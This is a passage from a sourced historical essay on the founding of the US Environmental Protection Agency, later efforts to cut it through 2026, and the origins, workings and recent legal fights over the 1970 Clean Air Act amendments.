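Nixon admitted in the message accompanying the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970) that he was breaking his own rule against creating independent agencies. His reasons were largely the Ash Council's, and some passages of the message repeat the council's memo almost word for word.

The council's memo gives the staff and estimated 1970 spending of the main units:

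| Unit | Previous home | Staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Water Quality Administration | Interior | 2,290 | $258.0 million |
| Environmental Control Administration (parts) | HEW | 1,865 | $51.4 million |
| National Air Pollution Control Administration | HEW | 1,020 | $81.4 million |
| Pesticide registration | Agriculture | 286 | $4.3 million |
| Pesticide research and residue limits | HEW | 82 | $3.5 million |
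| Radiation standards | Atomic Energy Commission | 20 | $0.5 million |

The figures for the Environmental Control Administration cover the whole organization, although only its solid waste and water hygiene bureaus and part of its radiation bureau moved to the EPA. The plan also transferred some smaller functions, including Interior's pesticide studies and the work of the Federal Radiation Council.

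The EPA's opening budget was $1.4 billion, according to *EPA: A Retrospective*, a press release for the agency's twentieth anniversary (EPA, 1990). About $1.2 billion of that was for water pollution, mostly as grants to cities for sewage treatment plants, so the agency's own regulatory work began with much less money than the total suggests.

Chuck Elkins, a White House budget examiner who worked on the plan, described the transfers in the EPA Alumni Association's *Behind the Scenes at the Creation of EPA*. He had argued that the uniformed officers of the Public Health Service should be able to move to the EPA without giving up their separate personnel system, because many of them held senior posts in the air and drinking water programs. His colleagues in the budget office disliked that system, but he won the argument. Only about half of HEW's radiation staff were to move, so two managers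 took turns picking people.

Elkins also explained that officials presented the plan to Congress as a way to coordinate existing programs. They said little about stronger regulation, which the administration was discussing with other congressional committees at the time. Congress could reject the plan but could not amend it, so the officials wanted to avoid giving anyone a reason to vote against the whole plan.

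The main opposition came from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a powerful congressional committee that protected the nuclear program. Under a compromise with the Atomic Energy Commission, the EPA would set radiation limits outside nuclear plants and the commission would keep control inside them. The Joint Committee still objected, but it could not remove the radiation clause without defeating the entire plan.

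### What Congress did in 1970 and 1984

Under the law of the time, a reorganization plan took effect after 60 days of continuous session unless the House or the Senate passed a resolution against it. Both chambers held hearings over the summer, and neither passed such a resolution. The plan provided for a further delay, and the EPA opened on 2 December.

Official accounts describe the EPA's creation loosely. EPA's page on its origins says that the House and Senate "approved" the plan, although they only had to let the deadline pass. The 1990 press release traces the agency to an "executive order". The difference matters because a president acting alone can revoke an executive order, while a reorganization plan took effect under a statute and had the force of law.

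Thirteen years later, a Supreme Court decision put that legal basis in doubt. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Court ruled that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, a power the reorganization law had given each chamber. Employers facing discrimination suits then argued that the whole law was invalid, along with a 1978 plan that had given new powers to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. A federal appeals court agreed with one of them in 1984. That October, Congress passed a short statute that ratified all earlier reorganization plans as law.

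The 1984 statute settled that the EPA legally existed and lawfully held the powers it had received from other departments, but it did not give the agency a charter. There is still no single law that sets out the EPA's overall mission, and its powers come from separate statutes on air, water, pesticides, waste and other subjects. Those statutes also protect the agency because they assign duties to its administrator. To abolish the EPA, Congress would have to repeal those duties or reassign them.

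The plan gave the administrator wide freedom to organize the agency. It provided for a deputy and up to five assistant administrators, and it let the administrator assign the transferred functions to any officer or unit. This freedom made the agency quick to set up, but it also let later administrators rearrange or close many of its offices without a new law.

### Ruckelshaus and visible enforcement

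William Ruckelshaus came to the EPA from the Justice Department. As a deputy attorney general in Indiana, he had toured the state's worst rivers, collecting samples and photographs to use against polluters. According to EPA's history, he thought the new agency's credibility mattered more than its organization chart, and that only action would establish that credibility. The Ash Council had wanted the EPA organized by function, with offices for research, standards and enforcement. Ruckelshaus partly adopted this structure but kept separate programs for air, water and other subjects, and the agency never finished reorganizing by function.

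Ruckelshaus wanted to show that the EPA would take on large institutions. A week after taking office, he told a convention of city officials that Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland were receiving formal notices giving them 180 days to stop violating water quality standards. Mayors complained that the federal government had not sent enough money for sewage plants, but he held that the duty to clean up did not depend on grants. Cleveland's mayor, Carl Stokes, accused him of singling out cities run by Democrats.

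The EPA turned next to companies. In its first year it referred 152 pollution cases to the Justice Department for prosecution, most of them about water. It relied on the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 while Congress debated stronger laws. Ruckelshaus started with water partly because the states already had standards for it and the public could easily picture a factory poisoning a river. Air pollution was politically harder because many people who complained about smog also drove cars.

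The Armco Steel case tested whether the White House would let the EPA enforce the law against a politically connected company. In September 1971 a federal judge found that Armco's Houston plant was dumping more than half a ton of toxic chemicals and several tons of ammonia into a shipping channel each day, and ordered it to stop. Armco's president complained to Nixon and warned that 300 people would lose their jobs. A White House aide pressed the EPA to propose a 60-day delay.

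John Quarles, the EPA's head of enforcement, telephoned his regional staff and learned that Armco had planned the layoffs before the EPA acted. The White House kept pushing for a compromise until the *Washington Star* reported that Armco had contributed significantly to Nixon's campaign. The company then agreed to install treatment equipment that met EPA guidelines, which gave the EPA most of what it wanted.

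The decision on the pesticide DDT took longer. In January 1971 a federal appeals court ordered Ruckelshaus to begin canceling DDT's registration and to consider suspending it immediately. After 60 days he declined to suspend it, finding no imminent danger. Staff who had moved over from the Agriculture Department had given him the same advice they gave their old boss. So the transfers provided the EPA with trained staff, but those staff brought some of the views the agency was supposed to replace. After months of hearings and two expert reports that favored a phase-out, Ruckelshaus banned most uses of DDT in June 1972.

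Elkins believes that the EPA's responsible conduct in these years was a main reason Congress trusted it with more power. This explanation fits the Clean Air Act amendments poorly, because Congress finished them within weeks of the agency's opening, before the EPA had much of a record. It is more plausible for the water pollution law of 1972 and the toxic substances law of 1976. By 1980 the EPA had 13,078 employees, more than twice as many as in its first year.

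### Four attempts to cut the agency

Since 1980 the EPA has faced four major attempts to cut or restrict it. The table compares the year before each attempt with the attempt's low point or final year, and rates the agency on the three senses of durability.

| Episode (fiscal years) | Enacted budget | Workforce | Formal survival | Working capacity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch (1980 to 1983) | $4.67 billion to $3.69 billion | 13,078 to 10,832 | Intact | Much weaker, later rebuilt | Weaker in practice, later restored |
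| Budget riders (1995 to 1996) | $7.24 billion to $6.52 billion | 17,508 to 17,082 | Intact | Slightly weaker | Mostly intact |
| First Trump term (2017 to 2021) | $8.06 billion to $9.24 billion | 15,408 to 14,297 | Intact | Slightly weaker | Weaker for a time |
| Zeldin (2025 to 2026) | $9.14 billion to $8.82 billion | 15,092 to 12,312 | Intact | Much weaker | Weaker, with court rulings to come |

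Nearly all the figures come from EPA's table of budgets and staffing since 1970. The budgets are not adjusted for inflation, and in the early years large swings in sewage grants make them a poor guide to capacity. Workforce is measured in full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one. The workforce figures for 2017, 2021 and 2026 are ceilings or targets, and the rest are actual staffing. The ratings are judgments, and those for authority are the least certain.

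### Anne Gorsuch, 1981 to 1983

Ronald Reagan's first EPA administrator was Anne Gorsuch, a conservative lawyer and former Colorado legislator. She said she wanted better environmental results "with fewer people and less money". She cut personnel by 23%, according to the 1990 press release, while the EPA's table shows a 17% drop between 1980 and 1983. The agency also referred half as many cases to the Justice Department, so polluters had less to fear even though the laws stayed the same.

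Gorsuch's downfall began with Superfund, a program Congress had created in 1980 to clean up abandoned waste sites. House committees suspected mismanagement and demanded internal documents about enforcement. Gorsuch withheld some of them on Reagan's instructions, and in December 1982 the House voted 259 to 105 to hold her in contempt. The Justice Department sued the House rather than prosecute her, but a judge dismissed the suit in February 1983. The White House then agreed to give Congress access to the documents.

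In the same months, dioxin contamination at Times Beach, Missouri, became national news and Reagan fired the head of the Superfund program. Gorsuch resigned in March. As the polls of the 1970s would suggest, Gorsuch could weaken enforcement while few voters were watching, but she lost her job once the agency was in the headlines.

Reagan asked Ruckelshaus to return. He and his deputy hired 2,000 people, and civil penalties rose in number and size. Ruckelshaus's chief of staff was reassured to find that some people he knew from the 1970s were still at the agency, which must have made rebuilding easier. *Staffing Fact Sheet Feb 2026* (2026), from the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA employees, lists 14,442 staff in Reagan's last year, more than when he took office. However, staffing did not rise back above its 1980 level until 1987.

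### The budget riders of 1995

After Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in 1994, the House tried to restrict the EPA through its yearly appropriation. The House's 1996 spending bill cut the agency's budget by about a third and included 17 riders (clauses attached to a spending bill), most of which barred the EPA from spending money on particular tasks. The riders covered subjects including wetlands, sewage overflows and toxic emissions from oil refineries.

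A rider can make a pollution statute useless while leaving it in force, by barring the agency from working on it, so the House sponsors did not need to repeal any popular law. But the riders drew attention, and a group of moderate Republicans joined Democrats in trying to remove them. They won the first vote in July 1995 but lost a second on a tie three days later. Bill Clinton vetoed the final bill that December.

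The compromise that became law in April 1996 left out most of the riders. It cut the EPA's budget by 10%, but staffing fell by only 2%, and by 1998 the budget was above its 1995 level. This episode had the mildest results of the four, though the House bill would have seriously damaged the agency's capacity and authority.

### Large requests, small cuts, from 2017

Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to reduce the EPA to "little tidbits". In his first budget request he sought about $5.7 billion for the agency, a cut of 31%, and his later requests were also far below existing funding. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress for his first two years in office, but Congress gave the EPA $8.8 billion for 2018 and $9.2 billion for 2021. The 2021 amount was 15% more than in 2017, although inflation offset much of the increase.

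Grants probably explain some of this resistance. In the 2026 budget, half of the EPA's money goes to states and tribes, largely for water systems, so a deep cut would affect the constituents of every member of Congress. Staff in Washington and the regional offices have no comparable protection. Between 2017 and 2021, the EPA's budget rose while the ceiling on its workforce fell by 7%.

Trump's appointees also loosened many pollution rules. Courts struck down some of these changes, and Joe Biden's administration reversed others after 2021, so the agency regained most of the authority it had lost.

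### Lee Zeldin's reductions, 2025 and 2026

Trump's second-term administrator, Lee Zeldin, has gone much further. In its 2026 budget request, the agency asked for $4.16 billion, a 54% cut, and a staff of 12,856 (EPA, 2025). It said it would carry out its core mission and legal duties while "eliminating wasteful spending" and returning responsibility to the states.

Congress again refused most of the cut. The House Appropriations Committee's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* (2025) proposed a 23% cut. Two days later, a Senate committee voted 26 to 2 for a bill that reversed many of the deepest cuts, according to Axios' *Senate EPA-Interior spending bill reverses Trump cuts* (2025). The law Trump signed on 23 January 2026 gave the EPA $8.82 billion, 3.5% less than the year before.

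The administration shrank EPA's workforce even though it did not get the budget cuts it wanted. EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026) lists 15,092 full-time equivalents for 2025 and a planned 12,312 for 2026, which is the lowest number since 1984 and below the 12,856 the administration had requested. The reduction came mostly from buyouts, early retirements and layoffs. An Inside Climate News analysis quoted in SEJ's *EPA Staffing Hits 40-Year Low As Trump Targets Its Public Health Experts* found that more than 4,000 employees left between January 2025 and January 2026, including a majority of team leaders.

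The Office of Research and Development, which did much of the science behind the EPA's rules, was hit hardest. In July 2025 Zeldin announced that it would close. Inside Climate News' *EPA Hits 40-Year Lows in Staffing* reports that he said its expertise would move to the offices that deal with air, water and other subjects, and that the agency would save nearly $750 million. Democrats in Congress called the plan "a catastrophe for public health".

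Staff in the EPA's science and technology account fell from 2,042 to 1,174, a drop of 43%. Putting scientists next to the people who write rules could make their research more useful, but relocation cannot account for most of the drop, because the main programs account, where relocated scientists would be likely to appear, also lost about 1,000 staff. Congress had meanwhile kept funding for the science account roughly level. The administration has asked to raise the science account's staff to 1,483 in 2027, so it seems to want some of that capacity back.

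A smaller unit, the Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, replaced the research office. Critics worry that its place within the Office of the Administrator exposes its work to political pressure. In June 2026 an EPA official acknowledged that the administration's priorities sway the agency's research (Graham, 2026, *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). All government research follows priorities to some degree, but the old office had more freedom to choose what to study. A senior official defended the agency's record and pointed to its research on microplastics and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals (Arcand, 2026, *Science Is 'Alive and Well' at This Trump Admin Agency*).

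*Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that the EPA put close to 150 employees on leave and investigated them after they signed a public protest letter. The agency later fired some, and many others faced suspension.

These cuts removed 18% of the staff, about the same share as Gorsuch's 17%, in roughly a third of the time. Rebuilding may also be harder because so many experienced managers have left. Zeldin has not faced a political crisis like the one that ended Gorsuch's tenure. Gorsuch's opponents controlled the House and could demand documents, while Republicans held both chambers throughout Zeldin's first two years.

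The EPA's funding for 2027 was still unsettled in mid-November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the spending bill. The administration had requested $4.2 billion, including an 83% cut in grants to states and tribes. Mike Simpson, the Idaho Republican in charge of the House bill, said that cut would not happen, and E&E News' *'Practical stewardship'* reports that his bill cuts the grants by 16%. The House bill also cuts enforcement funding by $169 million, or nearly half, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *House Committee Passes Spending Bill With Historic Number of Attacks on Environment* (2026), a statement by an advocacy group that opposes the bill.

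Zeldin has also narrowed what the EPA regulates, most importantly by repealing its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. Guillén, Bogardus and Colman (2026), in *Trump EPA air chief heads for the exit*, noted in July that the lasting effect of the agency's deregulation depended on whether the courts upheld it. A future administrator could hire new staff within a few years. But if the courts decide that the EPA never had some of these powers, only Congress could grant them, because the agency's authority over air pollution comes from the Clean Air Act.

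## The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970

The EPA opened with little power over air pollution. Four weeks later, on 31 December 1970, Nixon signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that gave the agency the core of its present authority over air pollution. The amendments required national limits on air pollution by fixed dates and based those limits on human health, regardless of cost. They also required a 90% cut in the main pollutants from new cars within about five years. The previous federal law, passed three years earlier, contained none of these requirements.

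### The laws before 1970

Congress first dealt with air pollution in 1955, in a two-page act that paid for research and offered help to states that wanted it. A 1963 act gave the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) a minor regulatory role, and a 1965 act let it set emission limits for new cars. In *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, Daniels, Follett and Davis describe a slow increase in federal authority during these years, with the states still in charge of nearly all regulation.

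The Air Quality Act of 1967 still left air quality standards to the states. HEW marked out regions and published the scientific evidence on each pollutant, and the states then set standards for each region and wrote plans to meet them. By 1970 HEW had designated only a fraction of the regions, and no state had a complete program. Competition for factories also gave states a reason to go slowly. Ruckelshaus later recalled that George Wallace, as governor of Alabama, had advertised in Indiana newspapers that companies could move south and pour some of their waste into the river.

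Edmund Muskie had led the Senate's work on the 1963 and 1967 laws. He came to the subject by accident. After he quarreled with Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, Johnson put him on the unglamorous Public Works Committee. Muskie was disappointed and asked why someone from Maine should care about air. By 1970, he was known as "Mr. Clean" and was the leading Democratic contender for the 1972 presidential election.

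In May 1970 a group working for the consumer advocate Ralph Nader attacked that reputation in a book on air pollution, John Esposito's *Vanishing Air* (1970). The book blamed Muskie for the weakness of the 1967 law and accused him of doing little about it since. It came out while Muskie's subcommittee was working on a new bill, so a cautious bill would have seemed to prove Nader right.

### Muskie and Nixon

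Nixon had begun the competition for stronger air pollution legislation with his February message on the environment. He told his adviser John Whitaker not to try to "out-clean" Muskie, because nobody could, and he worried about the cost to the economy. He wanted a position between Muskie's committee and its more conservative House counterpart. Even so, he called for national air quality standards, which went further than anything then before Congress. Eight days after the message, 29 Republican and four Democratic senators introduced a bill that included the standards.

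Muskie had opposed national standards, saying in 1968 that Congress should avoid "the straitjacket of Federal standards". He feared they would be only as strict as the most permissive state would accept. He changed his mind in 1970, partly because the limits were meant to protect health, and a government that set a tighter limit in one region than in another would seem to value some people's health more.

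Muskie then went well beyond Nixon. His December 1969 bill had required regulators to consider whether a limit was technically feasible, but the 1970 bill dropped that requirement. Nixon's officials had adopted a goal of cutting car emissions by roughly 90% by 1980, and the Senate bill made that cut a legal requirement for 1975.

The House passed its version in June with one vote against, and the Senate passed Muskie's version in September, 73 to 0. White House staff sourly called the result the "Muskie Bill", and Nixon did not invite Muskie to the signing.

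### Why the law was so strict

The simplest explanation is that the public demanded it. A White House poll in May 1971 found that 45% of Americans would shut down polluters even if many of their neighbors lost their jobs. The legal scholar Daniel Farber developed this explanation into a theory. He was the first to suggest that the environmental laws came from a "republican moment", a short period in which many people take part in politics and argue about the common good (Lazarus 2003, *A Different Kind of "Republican Moment" in Environmental Law*).

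Farber argued partly by ruling out self-interest as an explanation for the environmental laws. In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson had explained why industry usually has an advantage over a large public, whose members can leave the organizing to others and still benefit. By that reasoning, industry should have been able to block the laws, but Congress passed them anyway.

Schroeder, in *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment*, replies that self-interest could explain them quite well. He uses a standard equation for the reward a person gets from voting:

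R = pb − c + d

Here b is what the voter gains if the preferred candidate wins, p is the chance that one vote decides the election, c is the burden of voting, and d is the satisfaction of taking part. In Schroeder's account, b rose during the 1960s as incomes grew and people learned that pollution could make them ill. Since p is tiny in a large electorate, people would rarely vote because of b alone. But d could outweigh c for people who enjoyed belonging to a popular movement, and those who were going to vote anyway only had to pick the greener candidate.

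Schroeder also estimates how many votes were at stake. Eleven national environmental groups had 1.1 million members in 1972. If four times as many people were willing to vote on the issue, they would have made up 5% to 7% of the electorate, enough to interest any candidate. The multiplier of four is only an illustration, and Schroeder does not claim to settle whether voters were selfish or public-spirited.

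The voters' motives matter less than one might expect in explaining the law's strictness. Both kinds of voter would have wanted cleaner air and would probably have accepted a 1980 deadline. Public demand explains why almost nobody in Congress voted against the bill, but not why it became stricter with each draft.

Rivalry between politicians explains that better. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian (1985), in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution*, argue that Muskie and Nixon faced a "politicians' dilemma". Each would have preferred a more moderate law, but whoever offered the weaker proposal would have lost credit with voters, so both kept proposing stricter ones. An established environmental group could have protected both men from criticism by endorsing a compromise, but in 1970 the groups were too new to have the standing to do it.

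The record fits this account closely. Muskie gave up his objection to national standards and the feasibility test within months of Nixon's message and Nader's attack. But some of the toughest provisions came from senators who were not running against Nixon. Daniels and colleagues attribute much of the work on binding deadlines to Howard Baker, a Tennessee Republican, and Thomas Eagleton, a Missouri Democrat. They did it in closed meetings, where they could win little credit. The senators also distrusted carmakers, whom the Justice Department had accused of conspiring for more than a decade to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled that case in September 1969.

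A third explanation is that industry wanted a federal law. Carmakers did not want to build different cars for different states, and federal law could prevent that by displacing state law, which is called preemption. Elliott and his coauthors find this motive important in the federal laws of 1965 and 1967. The 1967 act barred states from setting their own emission limits for new cars, except for California, which already had some. So by 1970 carmakers had most of the protection they wanted, and they fought the new deadlines. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, did speak in favor of the 1970 law. He argued that government had to require cleaner cars because consumers would not choose to pay more for them. But Myers led a professional society, and the car companies took a different view.

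In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, Johnston (2014) offers another version of the industry argument. He thinks heavily developed states supported national rules because the rules raised costs for less developed states trying to attract factories. This is plausible for the limits on new plants, which fell hardest on places still industrializing. It explains less about the limits on cars, which were the same nearly everywhere, and senators from less developed states did not vote against the bill.

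Preemption helps explain why the federal government was regulating cars at all, and public demand explains why a strong law could pass. The rivalry best explains why the law was this strong, but with only one such law to examine, nobody can say how much weaker it would have been if Muskie had not wanted to be president.

### How the Act works

The 1970 amendments combined several kinds of rule:

- **National air quality standards.** The EPA sets a maximum concentration in outdoor air for each common pollutant. "Primary" standards must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and "secondary" standards protect such things as crops, buildings and wildlife.
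- **State plans.** Each state decides which polluters must cut emissions, and by how much, to meet the standards. If its plan is inadequate, the EPA must write one.
- **Standards for new plants.** New or substantially modified factories and power plants must meet national emission limits based on the best demonstrated methods of control. Here the EPA does consider cost.
- **Car standards.** The statute itself set the size and date of the cuts in exhaust emissions.
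- **Citizen suits.** Anyone may sue a polluter that violates an emission limit, or sue the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty.

Harrison and Portney, two economists who later reviewed the Act, listed its five most controversial parts. The first four parts described above cover four of those five.

The amendments set a deadline for each step. The EPA had 30 days to propose its first air quality standards and issued them in April 1971, for pollutants including sulfur dioxide, carbon monoxide and particles. The states then had nine months to submit plans, and the EPA had four months to judge them. The states had to meet the primary standards within three years of approval, which set the target for clean air at 1975, with extensions of up to two years.

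Many cities missed it, some by decades. The dates still mattered because they created duties that a court could enforce.

Muskie wanted the primary standards to protect the old, the young and the sick, who suffer at concentrations a healthy adult can tolerate. He argued that considering cost would "dilute" a law about health. In 2001 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets these standards. Economists often object that some pollutants have no completely safe level, so a rule that ignores cost gives the agency no clear point at which to stop tightening the standard. Defenders answer that states can consider cost later, when they choose how to meet the standard and how quickly to act within the deadlines.

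The arrangement left the states a great deal of power, with the EPA to back them up. Ruckelshaus called the agency the "gorilla in the closet". A state official could tell a company to cooperate or face the EPA. *Who's in the Driver's Seat?* (Harrington, McConnell and Walls, 1996) explains that the federal government set uniform standards for new cars while states remained responsible for meeting the air quality standards. A state with bad smog could inspect old cars or discourage driving, but only California could order cleaner new ones.

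The 1970 amendments contained the first citizen-suit clause in a federal environmental law. The clause requires a group to give 60 days' notice before suing, which gives the polluter or the agency time to fix the problem. The court may make the other side pay the group's legal costs.

The regulation of lead shows what citizen suits could achieve. In the mid-1970s the EPA accepted that lead in the air was harmful but declined to set an air quality standard for it, preferring to limit lead in gasoline. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued, and in 1976 the courts held that the Act required a standard once the EPA had found lead harmful and widespread. The agency issued one in 1978. A citizen suit can't force the EPA to do something the Act only permits, so its value depends on how often Congress made action mandatory.

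### The car standards in grams per mile

The statute required a 90% cut in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from the levels allowed for 1970 cars, starting with the 1975 model year. For nitrogen oxides, which had no federal limit yet, it required a 90% cut from the average level of 1971 cars, starting in 1976. In 1971 the EPA converted these percentages into grams per mile.

| Standard | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
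|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 4.1 | 34 | 4.0 |
| Target in the 1970 law | 0.41 (1975) | 3.4 (1975) | 0.4 (1976) |
| Actual limit, 1975 cars outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Actual limit, 1980 cars | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Actual limit, 1981 cars | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

A car driven 10,000 miles a year at the 1970 limit emitted 340 kilograms of carbon monoxide. The 1970 law would have cut that to 34 kilograms for a 1975 car, but the limit that applied in 1975 allowed 150 kilograms.

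The slippage began with a provision that let carmakers request a one-year delay if they could show that they had tried in good faith to comply and that the technology was not available. Ruckelshaus refused their requests in May 1972, and they went to court. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, decided in February 1973, the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to him.

Judge Harold Leventhal reasoned that if the EPA wrongly refused a delay, a major manufacturer might have to stop production, seriously damaging the economy, whereas wrongly granting one would make the air somewhat dirtier for a while. He therefore wanted good evidence that the companies could comply. The EPA had relied heavily on calculations of how test cars would perform over 50,000 miles, and Leventhal found that it had not shown these predictions to be reliable.

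In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the delay but set interim limits, with stricter ones in California. The limits were tight enough that most manufacturers turned to the catalytic converter, an exhaust canister in which metals such as platinum help turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Leaded gasoline ruins converters, so the EPA required larger gas stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. Most new American cars in the 1975 model year had converters.

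The oil embargo of late 1973 changed the politics of car emissions. Fuel economy had become almost as important as health in the debate over cars, according to a *Science* article that Muskie submitted to the Congressional Record (*Clean Air Act*, 1975). Congress postponed the standards in 1974. The EPA allowed another delay in March 1975, this time because it feared that converters would emit sulfuric acid. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 set the schedule in the last two rows of the table and allowed some models extra time on carbon monoxide. Cars met the original hydrocarbon target five years late and the carbon monoxide target at least six years late. The limit for nitrogen oxides did not reach 0.4 grams until the mid-1990s.

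The law failed to meet its deadlines, but it was much more successful at bringing in new technology. Catalytic converters arrived in the year Congress had chosen, and Johnson adds that the standards pushed engineers to rethink combustion as well as exhaust treatment. California might have forced some of these changes alone, but a single state's market would have given manufacturers less reason to redesign their whole range.

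Critics considered the Act too expensive. *Autos and Clean Air*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, put the cost of car controls at $5.4 billion for 1983 and added $9.76 billion for the rules on lead in gasoline. It called for reassessing the controls and argued that some of them eliminated jobs. The estimate covers only costs, and removing lead later proved to be one of the Act's most valuable effects.

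### Benefits and costs, 1970 to 1990

In 1990 Congress told the EPA to calculate whether the Act had been worth its cost. The agency's report, *The Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act, 1970 to 1990* (1997), estimated the costs at about $0.5 trillion in 1990 dollars and the benefits at $22.2 trillion, with a range from $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion.

The EPA got these figures by comparing the actual history of those twenty years with a hypothetical one in which the economy kept growing but pollution controls stayed as they were in 1970. It estimated emissions in both cases and used models to work out how dirty the air would have been. It then used health studies to estimate how many deaths and illnesses the extra pollution would have caused, and gave each a dollar value.

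Avoided deaths accounted for most of the total. For 1990 alone, the EPA estimated that the Act had prevented about 184,000 early deaths from particles and 22,000 from lead. It valued each at $4.8 million, based largely on how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Many of the people saved were old, and some economists think it makes more sense to value the years of life gained. When the EPA tried this, the value of avoided deaths fell from about $18 trillion to about $10 trillion.

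The most important criticism is that the EPA credited the Act with some improvements that would have happened anyway. The agency assumed that without the 1970 law, no state, city or company would have tightened its controls for twenty years. That is hard to believe, because California was already regulating cars and particle pollution had been falling in many cities before 1970. Johnston argues that by then states were regulating wherever they had an air pollution problem.

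This criticism lowers the estimate, but probably not enough to reverse the conclusion. Even at the bottom of the EPA's range, benefits would cover the costs if the Act had caused only a tenth of the improvement. The costs attributable to the Act would also be smaller, because companies would have paid for some of the cleanup without it. The totals are less useful for judging individual rules, because some provisions could cost more than they are worth even if the law's total benefits are many times its costs.

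### From smog to greenhouse gases

Congress has made two major revisions to the Act. The 1977 amendments protected areas where the air was already clean, gave polluted areas more time to meet air quality standards, and let other states adopt California's car standards. The 1990 amendments, which George H. W. Bush signed, created a market in permits to emit sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain, and listed 189 toxic pollutants for the EPA to control. Both passed with wide bipartisan support. Congress has not comprehensively revised the Act since, so the courts and the EPA extended it to climate change.

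The act's section on new vehicles requires the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from cars that, in the administrator's judgment, contributes to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 1999 a group of organizations asked the EPA to apply this section to greenhouse gases. The agency refused in 2003, saying that it lacked the authority to regulate them and would not do so even if it could.

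The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The majority held that the Act's broad definition of "air pollutant" covers greenhouse gases. It also held that the EPA could decline to regulate them only for reasons connected to the science or the statute, not because it preferred other policies.

In its endangerment finding of December 2009, the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, endanger health and welfare. Under the Act, the agency "shall" regulate such pollutants, so the finding required it to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles. The EPA later made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities.

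### The repeal of the endangerment finding

On 12 February 2026, the EPA repealed the 2009 finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, it gave these reasons:

- The Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects.
- New American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone.
- Regulating vehicle emissions is costly and futile.

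The August 2025 proposal had also argued that climate science was too uncertain, relying on a report by five scientists the Energy Department had selected. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law requiring advisory groups to hold open meetings and have balanced membership. The final rule rested mainly on the legal argument.

The law firm Jones Day's summary, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, names two recent Supreme Court rulings behind that argument. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court said agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

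The Supreme Court already interpreted the Act in *Massachusetts* and has not overruled that decision, which is a difficulty for the EPA. In the same 2007 decision, the Court rejected a version of the futility argument, reasoning that American transport produced over 6% of the world's carbon dioxide and that governments usually solve large problems in steps. But none of the five justices in that majority is still on the Court, which makes the precedent less secure.

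Seventeen health and environmental groups challenged the repeal on 18 February in the D.C. Circuit, which hears cases about national air rules. Eighteen young people sued the same day, and a trade association for electric transport sued two days later. In March, 24 states, along with cities and counties, filed another challenge.

The case has moved slowly. In April the court put preliminary motions ahead of arguments about whether the repeal was legal (Menton, 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). On 29 July most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause. They said the EPA had replaced its futility analysis after public comment closed, and they wanted it to reconsider (Menton, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, suspects them of trying to delay a final ruling until a new president takes office in 2029. That may be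 part of their thinking, but their complaint is also serious, because agencies must normally let the public comment on the basis for a rule. As of mid-August, the court had not decided the motions or set a schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026), another post from that side of the debate.

The courts' reasoning will matter as much as who wins. A later administration could make a new finding if the courts uphold the repeal because the evidence allowed it, but not if they agree that the Act gives the EPA no authority over greenhouse gases.

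For now, the repeal removes federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program expects the limits for power plants and for oil and gas facilities to be removed too. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked states from suing power companies over climate change under federal common law, because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating their emissions. The program points out that if the EPA doesn't have that job, industry could face those lawsuits again and states could try to write their own rules. Carmakers would then face the uncertainty that preemption was meant to prevent, although the Act's ban on separate state car standards remains in place. In 2025 Congress also voted to cancel the waivers for California's electric vehicle rules, a decision the state is contesting in court.

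The repeal leaves the rest of the Act in force, including the air quality standards, the state plans and the limits on carbon monoxide and other conventional pollutants from cars. Courts continue to apply it. The D.C. Circuit upheld a tighter national limit on soot that the Trump administration had asked it to strike down (Law360, *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule*). In August 2026 the administration successfully defended a Biden-era rule on secondary standards against a claim that it neglected whooping cranes and other protected species (Guillén 2026, *Trump admin wins defense of Biden-era EPA air rule*). Two environmental groups are also asking the D.C. Circuit to rule that the EPA must set standards for all types of incinerators, which it has declined to do for 25 years (Law360, *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*).

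## Two bodies of the same years that did not last
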